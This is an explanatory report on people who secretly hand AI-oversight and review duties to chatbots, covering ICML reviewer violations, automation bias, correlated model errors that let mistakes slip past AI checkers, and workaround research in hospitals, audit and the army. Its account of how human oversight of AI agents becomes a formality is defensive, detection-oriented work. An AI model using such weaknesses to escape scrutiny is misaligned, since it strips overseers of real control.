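# Undisclosed delegation of human oversight to AI: how to predict, detect and prevent it

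## What it means to hand an oversight duty to AI without saying so

Human oversight means requiring a person to check high-stakes work, including the work of AI systems, before others rely on it. Laws, contracts and professional codes assign these checks to people, who can now ask an AI to do the checking and put their own names to the answer. In March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) announced that it had caught 506 reviewers using a large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind chatbots) after they had agreed not to use one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) concede in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the test used to catch them may catch only careless reviewers, who feed a paper to an LLM and paste its output into the review.

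An oversight duty is a task of checking, approving, rating or auditing that a rule or contract assigns to a person. That person is the overseer. The main kinds are:

- Approving an AI agent's actions. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and many of them pause to ask permission before a consequential step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the "approval fatigue" that follows, when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.
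- Reviewing AI output, such as code, a medical summary or a risk score, before anyone acts on it.
- Rating the answers that developers use to train models.
- Peer review, in which researchers judge whether a paper deserves publication.
- Audit, whether of a company's accounts or of the trail an agent leaves behind. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe the second as reconstructing what happened after the agent has acted.
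- Decisions on individual cases, such as a benefit claim or an accusation of fraud.

### Three conditions

Undisclosed delegation occurs when an overseer lets an AI make a judgement that their duty requires them to make, then presents the judgement as their own.

First, the duty belongs to a person. If a bank assigns transaction screening to an AI and tells its regulator, the delegation is open, whether or not it was a good choice.

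Second, the judgement itself moves to the AI. ICML drew a line between assistance and judgement in the more permissive of its two reviewing policies. Reviewers under that policy may give a paper to an LLM, ask about background concepts, look for related work and polish their text. They may not ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline or questions for the authors. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, draw a similar line for decisions in general. They define delegation so that asking an LLM for background does not necessarily count, but basing a consequential decision on the LLM's answer with little verification or deliberation does.

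Third, the people who rely on the check do not know that it has been delegated to AI. They may be the overseer's employer, a regulator, a client or the person whose case is being checked, and telling one of them does not inform the others. The delegation is still undisclosed when a manager suspects that the team's reviews come from a chatbot but says nothing.

Breaking a rule about AI is different from delegating a duty. A reviewer under ICML's no-AI policy who had an LLM correct the grammar broke the rule but did not delegate the review. A claims officer whose employer has no rule about AI can delegate every decision without breaking any rule. Any count of rule violations will therefore include some people who did their own thinking and miss some who delegated it.

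Legal scholars described the wider pattern before chatbots were common. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) sorted automated decision systems by whether a human is involved and whether one appears to be. They used the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for systems that people wrongly believe involve a human, and expected companies and state agencies to create this impression on purpose because users dislike dealing with machines. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that advertise a human in the loop who has no evident effect on decisions. In both accounts the organisation misleads outsiders, whereas in undisclosed delegation the overseer misleads others, usually including the organisation. The overseer also keeps full authority to overrule the machine, so an organisation chart or a list of permissions will look correct.

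### Assistance, rubber-stamping and automation bias

Permitted assistance leaves the judgement with the person assigned to make it. Cases are harder when help with wording becomes help with content. Suppose a reviewer writes "baselines weak, claims too broad" and asks an LLM to turn this into a page. If the page contains a third objection that the reviewer had not thought of, and the reviewer leaves it in, the LLM has made part of the judgement. Summaries are also hard to classify. ICML lets reviewers ask an LLM clarifying questions about a paper but not for a summary of it, and Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, justify the ban by the goal of retaining human assessment. The argument against allowing summaries is that choosing what to leave out is already part of the assessment, though many careful readers would permit them.

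Rubber-stamping means approving without any real check, whether by a person or a machine. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, contrasts this "ceremonial" sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. The usual cause is volume. Approval of each decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). If an engineer grows tired of an agent's permission requests and writes a script that accepts them all, that is rubber-stamping, because no AI judges the requests. If the engineer instead has a second model read each request and decide, that is delegation, even if the model approves nearly every one.

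Automation bias is the tendency, usually unintentional, to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues list two related problems. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and complacency sets in when a system rarely needs correcting. Passi and Singh note that complacency can make a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers are meant to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who received incorrect LLM recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, even though they had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training.

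Someone who delegates knows, or would admit if they thought about it, that they have not judged the case, whereas someone under automation bias believes that they have. A borderline example is a caseworker who at first read every file before opening the AI's recommendation, later began to open the recommendation first, and has not disagreed with it for two months. There may be no particular day when this became delegation. One practical test is whether the caseworker could give a reason for yesterday's decision without rereading the AI's text.

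### Four types of overseer

Four kinds of conduct can lie behind the same signature.

A reviewer can act in four ways, and one person can do all four within a week. The checker examines the item and forms their own view. The rubber-stamper approves it without looking. The consulter asks an AI, weighs its answer against the item and then decides. The relayer passes on the AI's answer, perhaps after changing some of the wording. Only the relayer fully meets the second condition.

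The consulter is the hardest to classify, because consulting an AI looks like diligence and sometimes is. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 safety-related questions, with and without AI help, and took the most common answer of three raters on each. On questions that Claude Sonnet had got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. A second form of help, using Google's Gemini, showed a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% unaided, 61.7% and 64.5% with help), because aided raters did better on questions the model had got right. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the fall, but it suggests that a consulter can be as accurate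 as a checker on average and still be a worse safeguard, because a safeguard is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

Even a consulter who forms a view first may only have it repeated back if they share it when asking the AI for a second opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a model reproduced all of the clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% when it answered first.

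### Why a rule would require a person

Policymakers rarely say why they want a human involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking the blame and slowing the process down. Several have nothing to do with accuracy. Four reasons for wanting a human matter most for undisclosed delegation: errors that differ from an AI's, responsibility, legitimacy and confidentiality.

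The usual reason for requiring human oversight is that people make different mistakes from machines. Crootof and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. Human review still performed very badly, but its error rate was less than half the rate without it, though the two sets of cases may have differed.

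A second AI put in the person's place may make many of the same mistakes as the first. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families label the same 1,000 items. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are roughly twice as independent. The LLMs were from the 2025 generation, but more capable ones may not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities rise.

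Human errors are also only partly independent of a model's. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of their two models (0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones). In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and LLM errors were positively correlated, quite strongly on one of its two data sources. Some cases are hard for everyone. The argument for using a human because their errors are independent therefore depends on evidence and could fail for a particular task. For some checks, there is already evidence that an AI does better.

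The remaining reasons for human oversight do not depend on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. One is responsibility. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that an AI has no licence to lose and no liability, so institutions want a person who will answer for the decision. An overseer who delegates the judgement to an AI still takes the blame, having signed the decision, but can no longer explain it. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for failures shaped elsewhere, and an overseer who passes on an AI's judgement chooses to be in that position.

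Undisclosed delegation also puts legitimacy at risk. People accept adverse decisions more readily when the procedure looks fair, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare this with the rule that judges must step aside when they merely appear partial. They argue that a false appearance of human judgement deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest the decision. Someone who believes an official weighed their circumstances will frame an appeal differently from someone who knows a model did. The appearance lasts until somebody discovers the delegation, which then casts doubt on the overseer's earlier decisions too, including the honest ones.

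Another reason is confidentiality. An overseer may receive an unpublished paper, a patient's file or a client's accounts in confidence. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, treats any LLM use that breaches the confidentiality of a submission as a violation of its code of ethics. This reason is narrower than the others, because a secure tool inside the organisation can keep the material confidential. But an overseer who hides the use of AI is unlikely to have asked which tools are secure.

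### How many errors get through

Suppose a system errs on 5% of the items it handles, and an overseer must check every item. The share of all items that are wrong but approved is the system's error rate times the share of errors the overseer misses. If the overseer checks independently and misses 20% of the errors, that share is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. If the overseer instead relays the verdict of a model similar to the system, and that model misses 90% of the errors, the share rises to 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%.

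| Overseer | Share of errors missed | Errors approved per 10,000 items | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 20% | 100 | Signature |
| Consulter | about 55% | about 275 | Signature |
| Relayer | 90% | 450 | Signature |
| Rubber-stamper | 100% | 500 | Signature |

All of these figures are illustrative. The consulter's row assumes that seeing an AI's answer reduces a person's catches by the same fraction as it did with Sonnet in the study by Shi and colleagues, which is a crude assumption because the settings differ.

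How plausible is the 90%? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the shared error is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can reach 5% if they overlap as much as possible.

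If the relayed model has the same 5% error rate as the system under review and the two err independently, only 0.25% of items would slip past both, far fewer than the checker lets through. For 4.5% to slip past, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.89, which fits an overseer who consults a near copy of the system that produced the work. Kohli's nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, and 0.60 for the most similar pair. At those correlations, 2.1% and 3.1% of items would slip past, two to three times as many as the checker lets through. The correlations come from benchmarks on which the models erred about a third of the time, so they are only a rough guide to a system that errs 5% of the time.

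Choosing another company's model helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. But Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models and found that, although pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, the share of false claims that both models accepted changed by less than one percentage point and did not always fall.

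The table also shows that the harm depends on what the overseer would otherwise have done. A relayer who would have been a checker adds 350 errors per 10,000 items. One who would have been a rubber-stamper removes 50, although the delegation is still objectionable on grounds of responsibility, legitimacy and confidentiality. The organisation cannot tell from the signatures which has happened, and the number of rejections may mislead it. Leaving false alarms aside, the checker sends back 400 items and the relayer 50. A manager who does not know the system's true error rate may take the lower figure as evidence that the system has improved.

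## Why people evade the checks they are supposed to make

People signed off on checks they had not made long before AI could make the checks for them. Much of the research on this habit concerns workarounds, which are deliberate departures from a prescribed way of working to get past an obstacle or reach a goal. The term comes from studies of office computing in the 1980s. In *Theory of Workarounds*, Steven Alter (2014) used examples from some 300 articles on hospitals, public agencies, factories and businesses to build a general account of how workarounds arise.

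### How a workaround comes about

Alter's definition is broad. It covers any purposeful change that people make to an existing way of working because they believe something stands between them and a goal. Four conditions have to hold:

- There is an established process, policy or set of practices to depart from.
- Someone has a goal in that situation, which may be the organisation's or their own.
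- Something gets in the way, or could seem to. It may be a fault or a shortage, but it may also be a rule or a manager's expectation.
- The person can think of a way round it and carry it out.

Chatbots have changed the last condition most. Undisclosed delegation is a workaround under this definition, but automation bias is not, because the definition excludes accidents and inattention. For Alter, a workaround may be entirely ethical, doubtful or fraudulent.

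Suppose that an official has to approve 60 benefit claims a day but has time to read only 40. Alter's account starts with the managers who set the target and the designers of the process, whose intentions may differ from each other's or from the official's own interests. The official then notices that they can't meet the target and read every claim carefully. They consider complaining, staying late, skimming, or approving unread every claim from an office with a good record. They weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks of each option, along with any ethical qualms, and pick one or carry on as before. The local effect is that the official meets the target, but elsewhere wrong payments go out and a manager concludes that 60 claims a day is reasonable.

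Rewards and controls affect this sequence at different points. In Alter's view, a reward system that aligns personal interests with the organisation's makes people less likely to consider a harmful workaround at all, while a good control system makes it more likely that someone will notice one. Paying the official per claim would therefore increase the temptation, and having a colleague reread a sample would increase the risk of being caught. But Alter also cites a study which concluded that tighter control may produce more false data. In that study, a quality-control group demanded forms about project plans, and staff sometimes filled them in with invalid data to buy time.

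One of the patterns Alter describes, pretending to comply, matters especially for oversight. Under pressure to meet production targets, social workers at a children's agency logged cases as complete while holding them for further review. In another workplace, employees got through mandatory training by repeatedly pressing the return key. Both groups left a false record, although the social workers were trying to help their clients and the trainees just wanted to go home.

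The other pattern is the shadow system, a private spreadsheet, database or paper file that staff keep because the official system does not meet their needs. Some shadow systems bypass supervisory review, or the rule that nobody should both make and approve a transaction. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without approval, is a similar but more recent practice. Managers sometimes know about such workarounds. Alter describes a hotel employee who paid for a private network connection to get around the company's internet limits, with the tacit support of the boss and the hotel's general manager.

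### Checks that get in the way of the work

Hospitals introduced barcode scanners to confirm that each patient gets the right drug and dose, by the right route and at the right time. The nurse scans the drug and then the patient's wristband, and an alert appears if they do not match. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff used these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of records from four of the hospitals.

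Researchers found 15 types of workaround among hospital staff. In seven, staff left out a step, in one they did the steps in the wrong order, and in seven they added or changed a step without authorisation. Some nurses made spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorjambs, carts and supply rooms, or wore them on their sleeves, so that they could scan them without going to the bedside. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and in another workaround some of these nurses confirmed the drug without looking at it.

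Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of the 15 workarounds. Batteries died, carts were too big for patients' rooms, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because somebody had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Technological and organisational problems each contributed to all 15 workarounds, and slow or difficult scanning contributed to 14. The researchers judged that none of the workarounds was malicious.

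Nurses overrode the scanner for 10.3% of about 308,000 recorded drug administrations. That figure doesn't measure how often they worked around the check, because some overrides were sensible and some workarounds produced no override. For example, a nurse who scans the spare wristband on the doorjamb leaves a perfect record. Roughly three quarters of the overrides that the researchers could classify had a note that the item would not scan, with no cause given, and only three overrides had a note to the effect that scanning a drug was unnecessary. These reasons may be unreliable, because it is easier to report a faulty scanner than to admit being in a hurry.

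Barcode scanning did work when staff used it. Over one year, staff at four of the hospitals apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts. But Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites a newer observational study that found problems with scanning were still rampant 13 years later.

These findings apply best to checks that depend on equipment or a fixed sequence of steps, such as confirming an AI agent's action on a slow approval screen. Some obstacles to these checks can be fixed directly, as when a hospital replaces a battery. If the check consists of reading something and forming a view, the obstacle is more likely to be a lack of time.

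### Checks that take longer than the budget

An auditor works through a programme of tests on a company's accounts and signs each step when it is done. Signing before the required work is complete is called premature or false sign-off. Auditing resembles many other oversight duties more closely than barcode scanning does, because it requires judgement, auditors often work alone, and the signature may be the main evidence that they did the work.

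Audit firms budget hours for each part of an audit. Suppose an auditor has eight hours for work that needs twelve. The auditor can ask for four more, work them without recording them (underreporting), or sign for tests that nobody has done (premature sign-off). Only premature sign-off leaves tests undone, but both it and underreporting make eight hours look like enough, so next year's budget is likely to be just as tight.

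Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff at the Big Eight, then the largest accounting firms, and concluded that premature sign-off was "not uncommon" but did not seem frequent. According to a summary by Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, about 58% of the auditors in that study had done it at some point in their careers.

People may not admit to evading checks when asked directly. *A Comparative-Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs* (Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 1997) therefore compared direct questions with a randomised-response method, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one. Nobody can tell which question an individual answered, but researchers can still estimate the total for the group. This method produced an average estimate of almost ten premature sign-offs per auditor a year. More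 than 78% of auditors admitted to at least one in the previous year.

The two figures are weak evidence for Arnold and colleagues' suggestion that the problem may have been getting worse. In any one group, the share who did something last year cannot be larger than the share who have ever done it, so the difference must come from who was surveyed, how they were asked, or a real change, and the figures alone don't show which. The figures do fit together in another way, because premature sign-off can be rare per signature and still be something that most auditors do. If an auditor signs 500 steps a year (an invented number), ten false signatures are only 2% of them.

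Raghunathan describes the practice as a commonly cited result of time and budget pressure. In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, both senior and junior auditors associated reduced audit quality more with tight budgets than with tight deadlines, even though the seniors faced deadline pressure more often and most of them found it more stressful. One possible reason is that a team can meet a deadline by working longer, but the extra hours count against its budget. This evidence rests on what auditors believe, however, and those who have skipped a test have a reason to blame the budget.

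The evidence on rewards only partly fits Alter's theory. *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting* reports a statistical model in which accountants who judged actions by their consequences, and those who expected a reward, were more likely to underreport their hours. Neither factor was significantly related to premature sign-off, which means signing for work that was not done. The study's explanation is that accountants see premature sign-off as a more serious ethical matter and decide about it differently. A non-significant result does not show that rewards have no effect, and experiments that vary auditors' pay are a better test. But the difference is a reason not to assume that people falsify checks for the same reasons that they underreport hours.

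### Requirements that do not fit into the year

Sometimes full compliance is impossible because the requirements take more time than people have. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 US Army War College study which found that company commanders had to give their soldiers 297 days of training in 256 available days. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies could finish every mandatory task in the cycle that prepares units for deployment.

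Commanders nevertheless had to report on compliance, and admitting a shortfall was seldom acceptable. Wong and Gerras talked to scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, about what they did instead. Many at first denied ever making a false report, but the officers usually began to admit it after about 20 minutes. One captain said that a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another unit gave its quarterly training on sexual assault as a one-line instruction over the radio.

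The squad's certificates are a close parallel to undisclosed delegation. Somebody competent did the work, perhaps better than the others would have, but the record named them instead. Nobody could have told from the test scores alone that eight soldiers had not done the training.

Staff officers at the Pentagon who received the reports told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data. One said that "the façade goes all the way up," and another had sent in inaccurate figures in an earlier post.

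Wong and Gerras explain the officers' behaviour partly by "ethical fading", in which a choice stops looking like a moral one. Phrases such as "checking the box" contribute to this, as does repetition, since an officer who signs for hundreds of trivial things becomes numb to what a signature means. Distance also contributes, because most officers would be very uncomfortable telling a superior face to face that their unit had done training it had not done, but ticking a box on a form is easier. Officers who still had doubts told themselves that the requirement was stupid or that they were protecting their soldiers, for example by getting them home on leave.

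Officers were also confident that they could tell which requirements were trivial, but they disagreed about which ones were. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by mistake, while others called this a serious breach of discipline. So an organisation that relies on people to skip only the unimportant checks does not know which checks they are skipping.

The study does not estimate how often officers report falsely. The officers were not a random sample, and the most striking quotations may not be typical. The strongest evidence is the comparison of days required with days available, which does not depend on whether the officers were candid. Anyone who runs an oversight duty can make the same comparison by multiplying the number of items by the minutes an honest check takes, then comparing the total with the time reviewers have.

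### Departures that nobody notices or minds

In Alter's account, a person sees an obstacle, considers the options and picks one. Two older ideas from sociology describe cases in which the person never makes such a choice, or in which the organisation does not really want the check.

Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after take-off in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they accepted the damage as a tolerable risk and used that judgement as the starting point for the next, so their standard shifted in steps too small for anyone to object to. Vaughan concluded that the people involved were mostly following the rules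 as they understood them.

Checking is unusually prone to this kind of drift because most skipped checks do no harm. If 5% of items contain an error, an overseer who skips 20 checks still has a 36% chance of missing no errors. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is about the same after 100 skipped checks. An error that does get through may surface years later or in another department. Overseers therefore wrongly learn from experience that the checks were unnecessary.

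The habit can also spread. In *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms for Restructuring and Redesigning Organizations*, Wolf, Bartelheimer and Beverungen (2020) followed nine workarounds in three organisations and found that they passed to co-workers who saw or heard about them. Someone who joins the team later may learn the workaround as the ordinary way to do the job and not realise that they are evading a check.

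The other idea is decoupling, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal practices because regulators, funders or the public expect them, not because the practices help with the work. If such a practice conflicts with getting things done, the organisation keeps it on paper but doesn't follow it in the actual work. It also avoids inspecting too closely, since an inspection would expose the gap. The humanwashing that Wilson and colleagues describe is an example of decoupling, since the human in the loop has no evident effect.

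In Alter's theory, the overseer usually works around something management wants. Under decoupling, however, management wants the signature, so an overseer who supplies it quickly does what the organisation rewards. Alter's examples include a child welfare service that had seven days to complete each assessment. Complex cases took longer, so the service evaded the deadline by inventing a new category of review that hid the continuing work, and its staff followed the new procedure.

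The Army study has examples of all three causes. The squad that picked one soldier to take the test was short of computers and time. Officers who invented dates for counselling sessions, taking care only to avoid weekends, no longer saw anything odd in it. The Pentagon collected data that its own staff did not believe. Each cause needs a different remedy. More time helps if time is the obstacle, but it helps less if a team has forgotten what the check used to involve, and not at all if nobody reads the result.

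### The case for workarounds

Many researchers think that organisations are too quick to treat workarounds as misconduct. Written procedures cannot anticipate everything, and following them to the letter can do harm. Nurses, for example, sometimes gave an urgently needed drug without stopping to scan it. Alter cites engineers who knew that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered false temperatures to get the right ones. He also cites a study of local government which concluded that workarounds are essential to putting policy into practice, because they break a procedure while respecting its intent. Some workarounds even add a check. Staff at a community college counted records by hand because they did not trust the computer's totals.

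Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019) suggest in *Conceptualizing Workarounds* that many workarounds respond to bad technology or dysfunctional routines, and that these may therefore have prevented more medical errors than they caused. This is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody has counted both the errors prevented and the errors caused.

Workarounds also show where systems are badly designed. One hospital system studied by Koppel and colleagues replaced the batteries in all its machines after finding that battery failures repeatedly caused problems. Koppel and colleagues argue that following a policy should nearly always be easier than working around it, and that repeating the rules or adding new ones may not help. Wong and Gerras similarly want the Army to cut its requirements and verify minor ones by sampling, so that an officer's signature can be trusted again.

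The defence is persuasive for the nurse with the urgent drug, because the patient still gets what the rule was meant to secure. It is weaker for the second nurse who confirms without looking, because that rule is meant to make a second person look, which a signature alone does not achieve. It is equally weak for a reviewer or auditor who skips the reading, even if the deadline is foolish.

A workaround can help a hospital improve the design of a check only if the hospital finds out about it. A nurse who overrides the barcode scanner and types in a reason tells the hospital that something is wrong. A nurse who instead scans a copy of the patient's barcode stuck to a doorjamb gets around the same problem but hides it, so the hospital won't learn of it unless somebody happens to be watching. Doing this doesn't make someone a bad nurse, and a hospital that punishes overrides will get more of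 these hidden workarounds.

### Why the theory explains better than it forecasts

Alter adjusted the theory until it fitted the examples he had found, so their fit is unsurprising. He acknowledges this, and also that his search found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but did not attempt. That gap is a serious problem for forecasting. If every auditor who signs off prematurely is short of time, the shortage may be the cause, or all auditors may be short of time. Finding out which would require looking at auditors who did the work before signing.

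The barcode study has a similar limit. Koppel and colleagues linked one workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, to 19 of the 31 causes they identified. A hospital that used this list to look for problems would probably find some, but it could not use the list to predict which ward will have the most. The researchers also did not claim to know which causes or workarounds lead to the most errors.

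Later work has done little to turn the theory into predictions. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reviewed 84 papers and found that several quoted Alter's definition but none used his theory. Most of the research relied on interviews and observation, which help discover what people do but are poor at measuring how often they do it. One exception used surveys to test a statistical model and found that people who were more satisfied with a system worked around it less. *Understanding theory of workarounds in practice* (2019) applied Alter's steps, but only to sort 20 existing papers. *A chronology of definitions*, a history of the field, finds that researchers have put much effort into categorizing workarounds but little into explaining why employees create them.

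Researchers disagree about what counts as a workaround. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk propose that a workaround must pursue the same goal as the official procedure, which would exclude sabotage and some of Alter's examples of cheating. By that definition, a reviewer who uses a forbidden method because it seems to give a sounder judgement is using a workaround, but one who uses it only to get the task done is not. A survey about workarounds could therefore miss the second reviewer, even if both submitted identical reviews.

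Alter describes a stronger test, in which researchers would gather new cases, including workarounds that people abandoned or never tried, and check whether the theory describes how each one unfolded. For oversight duties, that would mean studying overseers who read the file despite having the same workload, pay and opportunity to skip it as those who didn't.

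## How to predict which oversight posts will be handed to AI

An organisation with dozens of oversight duties cannot investigate them all, so it has to guess where overseers are most likely to be letting an AI make the judgement. In Alter's theory, a workaround needs a goal, an obstacle and a feasible way round it. The first seven predictions in this table apply that idea to AI. The eighth comes from *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which uses a mathematical model to study when workers rely on AI and when they check it.

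| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Overseers delegate more when they have more items than time | A manager halves the load of a random group, and the group delegates as much as before |
| They delegate more when errors are rare | Planting extra errors among the items does not reduce delegation |
| They delegate more when the duty calls for a text or score that an AI can produce | Equally sensitive tests find as much delegation in checks that require a site visit |
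| They delegate more when they seldom hear about errors they missed | Overseers who start to receive this feedback delegate as much as those who do not |
| They delegate more when they can use AI in private | Similar overseers delegate as much in a supervised office as at home |
| They hide it most where admitting it would cost them most | A credible promise of no penalty produces as many new admissions in low-cost posts as in high-cost ones |
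| It spreads in teams where colleagues have done it unpunished | New recruits to such teams delegate no more than new recruits elsewhere |
| A person switches to delegation abruptly | Individual records show a gradual slide |

Most of the evidence concerns AI use at work in general. It may help an organisation decide where to look first, but it is not enough to estimate how many overseers in a given post delegate to AI.

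### Workload, errors and the type of output

The most direct evidence on workload comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomised experiment and survey at ICML 2026. Many reviewers who had pushed the limits of the LLM rules said they had too much work and too little time. They had a motive to say so, like auditors who blame tight budgets for skipped tests. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of about 48,000 people, found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and complacent use of AI, such as relying on its output without evaluating it. The correlation is modest, and causation could run in either direction. In organisations that use AI, 26% of employees said it had increased their workload.

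AI can also create the workload that tempts people to delegate. In *Like drinking from a firehose*, Tate and Yang describe organisations where someone with little expertise can use AI to generate a plausible 50-page report in under half an hour, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They estimate that the drafter used to do about 80% of the work on a document and the reviewer 20%, and that the reviewer now does more than 80%. Some reviewers cannot keep up and "let it go".

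An overloaded overseer may rubber-stamp the work or delegate the review to an AI. Which they do probably depends on what they have to submit. They don't need an AI to click "approve", but they are more likely to use one if they have to write a page of comments.

Overload should also matter more where people cannot refuse the work. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found that reviewers in that field had a high and unsustainable load, and one respondent planned to turn down any review in 2026 that did not fascinate them. Reviewers who can decline have less reason to delegate. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers in computational linguistics, instead requires every author who submits a paper to review others and rejects the papers of those who do not comply, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025).

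There is better evidence that people use AI when they have to produce text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, relied on LLMs to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used LLMs for open-ended questions. Researchers may find more delegation in written work partly because AI can leave traces in wording but not in a click.

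Scores and labels may be just as vulnerable. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people had a strong tendency to adopt an LLM's suggested labels. The suggestions made them feel more confident but did not make them faster. The annotators were given the suggestions openly, so the experiment did not test whether people hide their use of AI. But if people rely on an AI's answers even when this saves them no time, a lighter workload will not always stop them.

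There is much less evidence that rare errors and weak feedback predict which posts will be handed to AI. Both predictions rest mainly on the earlier point that most skipped checks do no visible harm. *LAAF* reports warnings that fluent output can turn a review into a formality even when the reviewer is not overloaded. This may be because fluent work looks free of errors. Rare errors and weak feedback usually occur together, so separating their effects would require an experiment that varied one at a time.

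### Who hides AI use, and from whom

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,000 people. Among employees who use AI at work, 61% had avoided revealing their use of it, and 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines. These figures are often quoted, but they include everyone who answered "rarely". Without those people, they fall to 42% and 31%.

Neither question was about checking. Someone who lets a chatbot tidy an email and doesn't mention it has avoided revealing AI use, and few employers would care. The survey shows that concealment is common, but it does not show that 61% of overseers delegate. It is also about two years old. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* reported a newer poll of 7,200 adults in July 2026. In that poll, 46% said they would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name, while 54% thought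 other people should reveal it. The pollster, Use.AI, sells access to AI tools, and the poll measured intentions rather than behaviour.

People do seem less willing to admit using AI when the admission could harm them. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research which found that people conceal AI use more in high-stakes or sensitive tasks and in tasks that reflect on them personally. Many oversight duties fit that description, because the organisation is paying for the overseer's own judgement. Overseers also have some reason to fear admitting it, since evaluators in the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) marked workers down for using AI. An organisation should therefore be careful about treating a low number of admissions as good news, because the posts with the fewest may be those where people have the most to lose.

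*The Fabricated Front* (2026), which analyses workers' own accounts, found that workers tended to hide AI use from managers and evaluators but were open about it with peers. One worker's team hid its AI use from management and the product staff, and the worker used the day this saved to take a long weekend. Consultants hid their time savings from fixed-price clients but shared their methods with other consultants. The study's explanation is that peers can often recognise AI use anyway, whereas people higher up cannot.

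This openness gives the habit a way to spread. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 63% of employees who use AI had seen or heard of others using it inappropriately, and 47% said they had done so themselves. The difference is weak evidence of spread, because several people can notice the same colleague. To show that delegation spreads, researchers would have to follow teams over time and see who started after whom.

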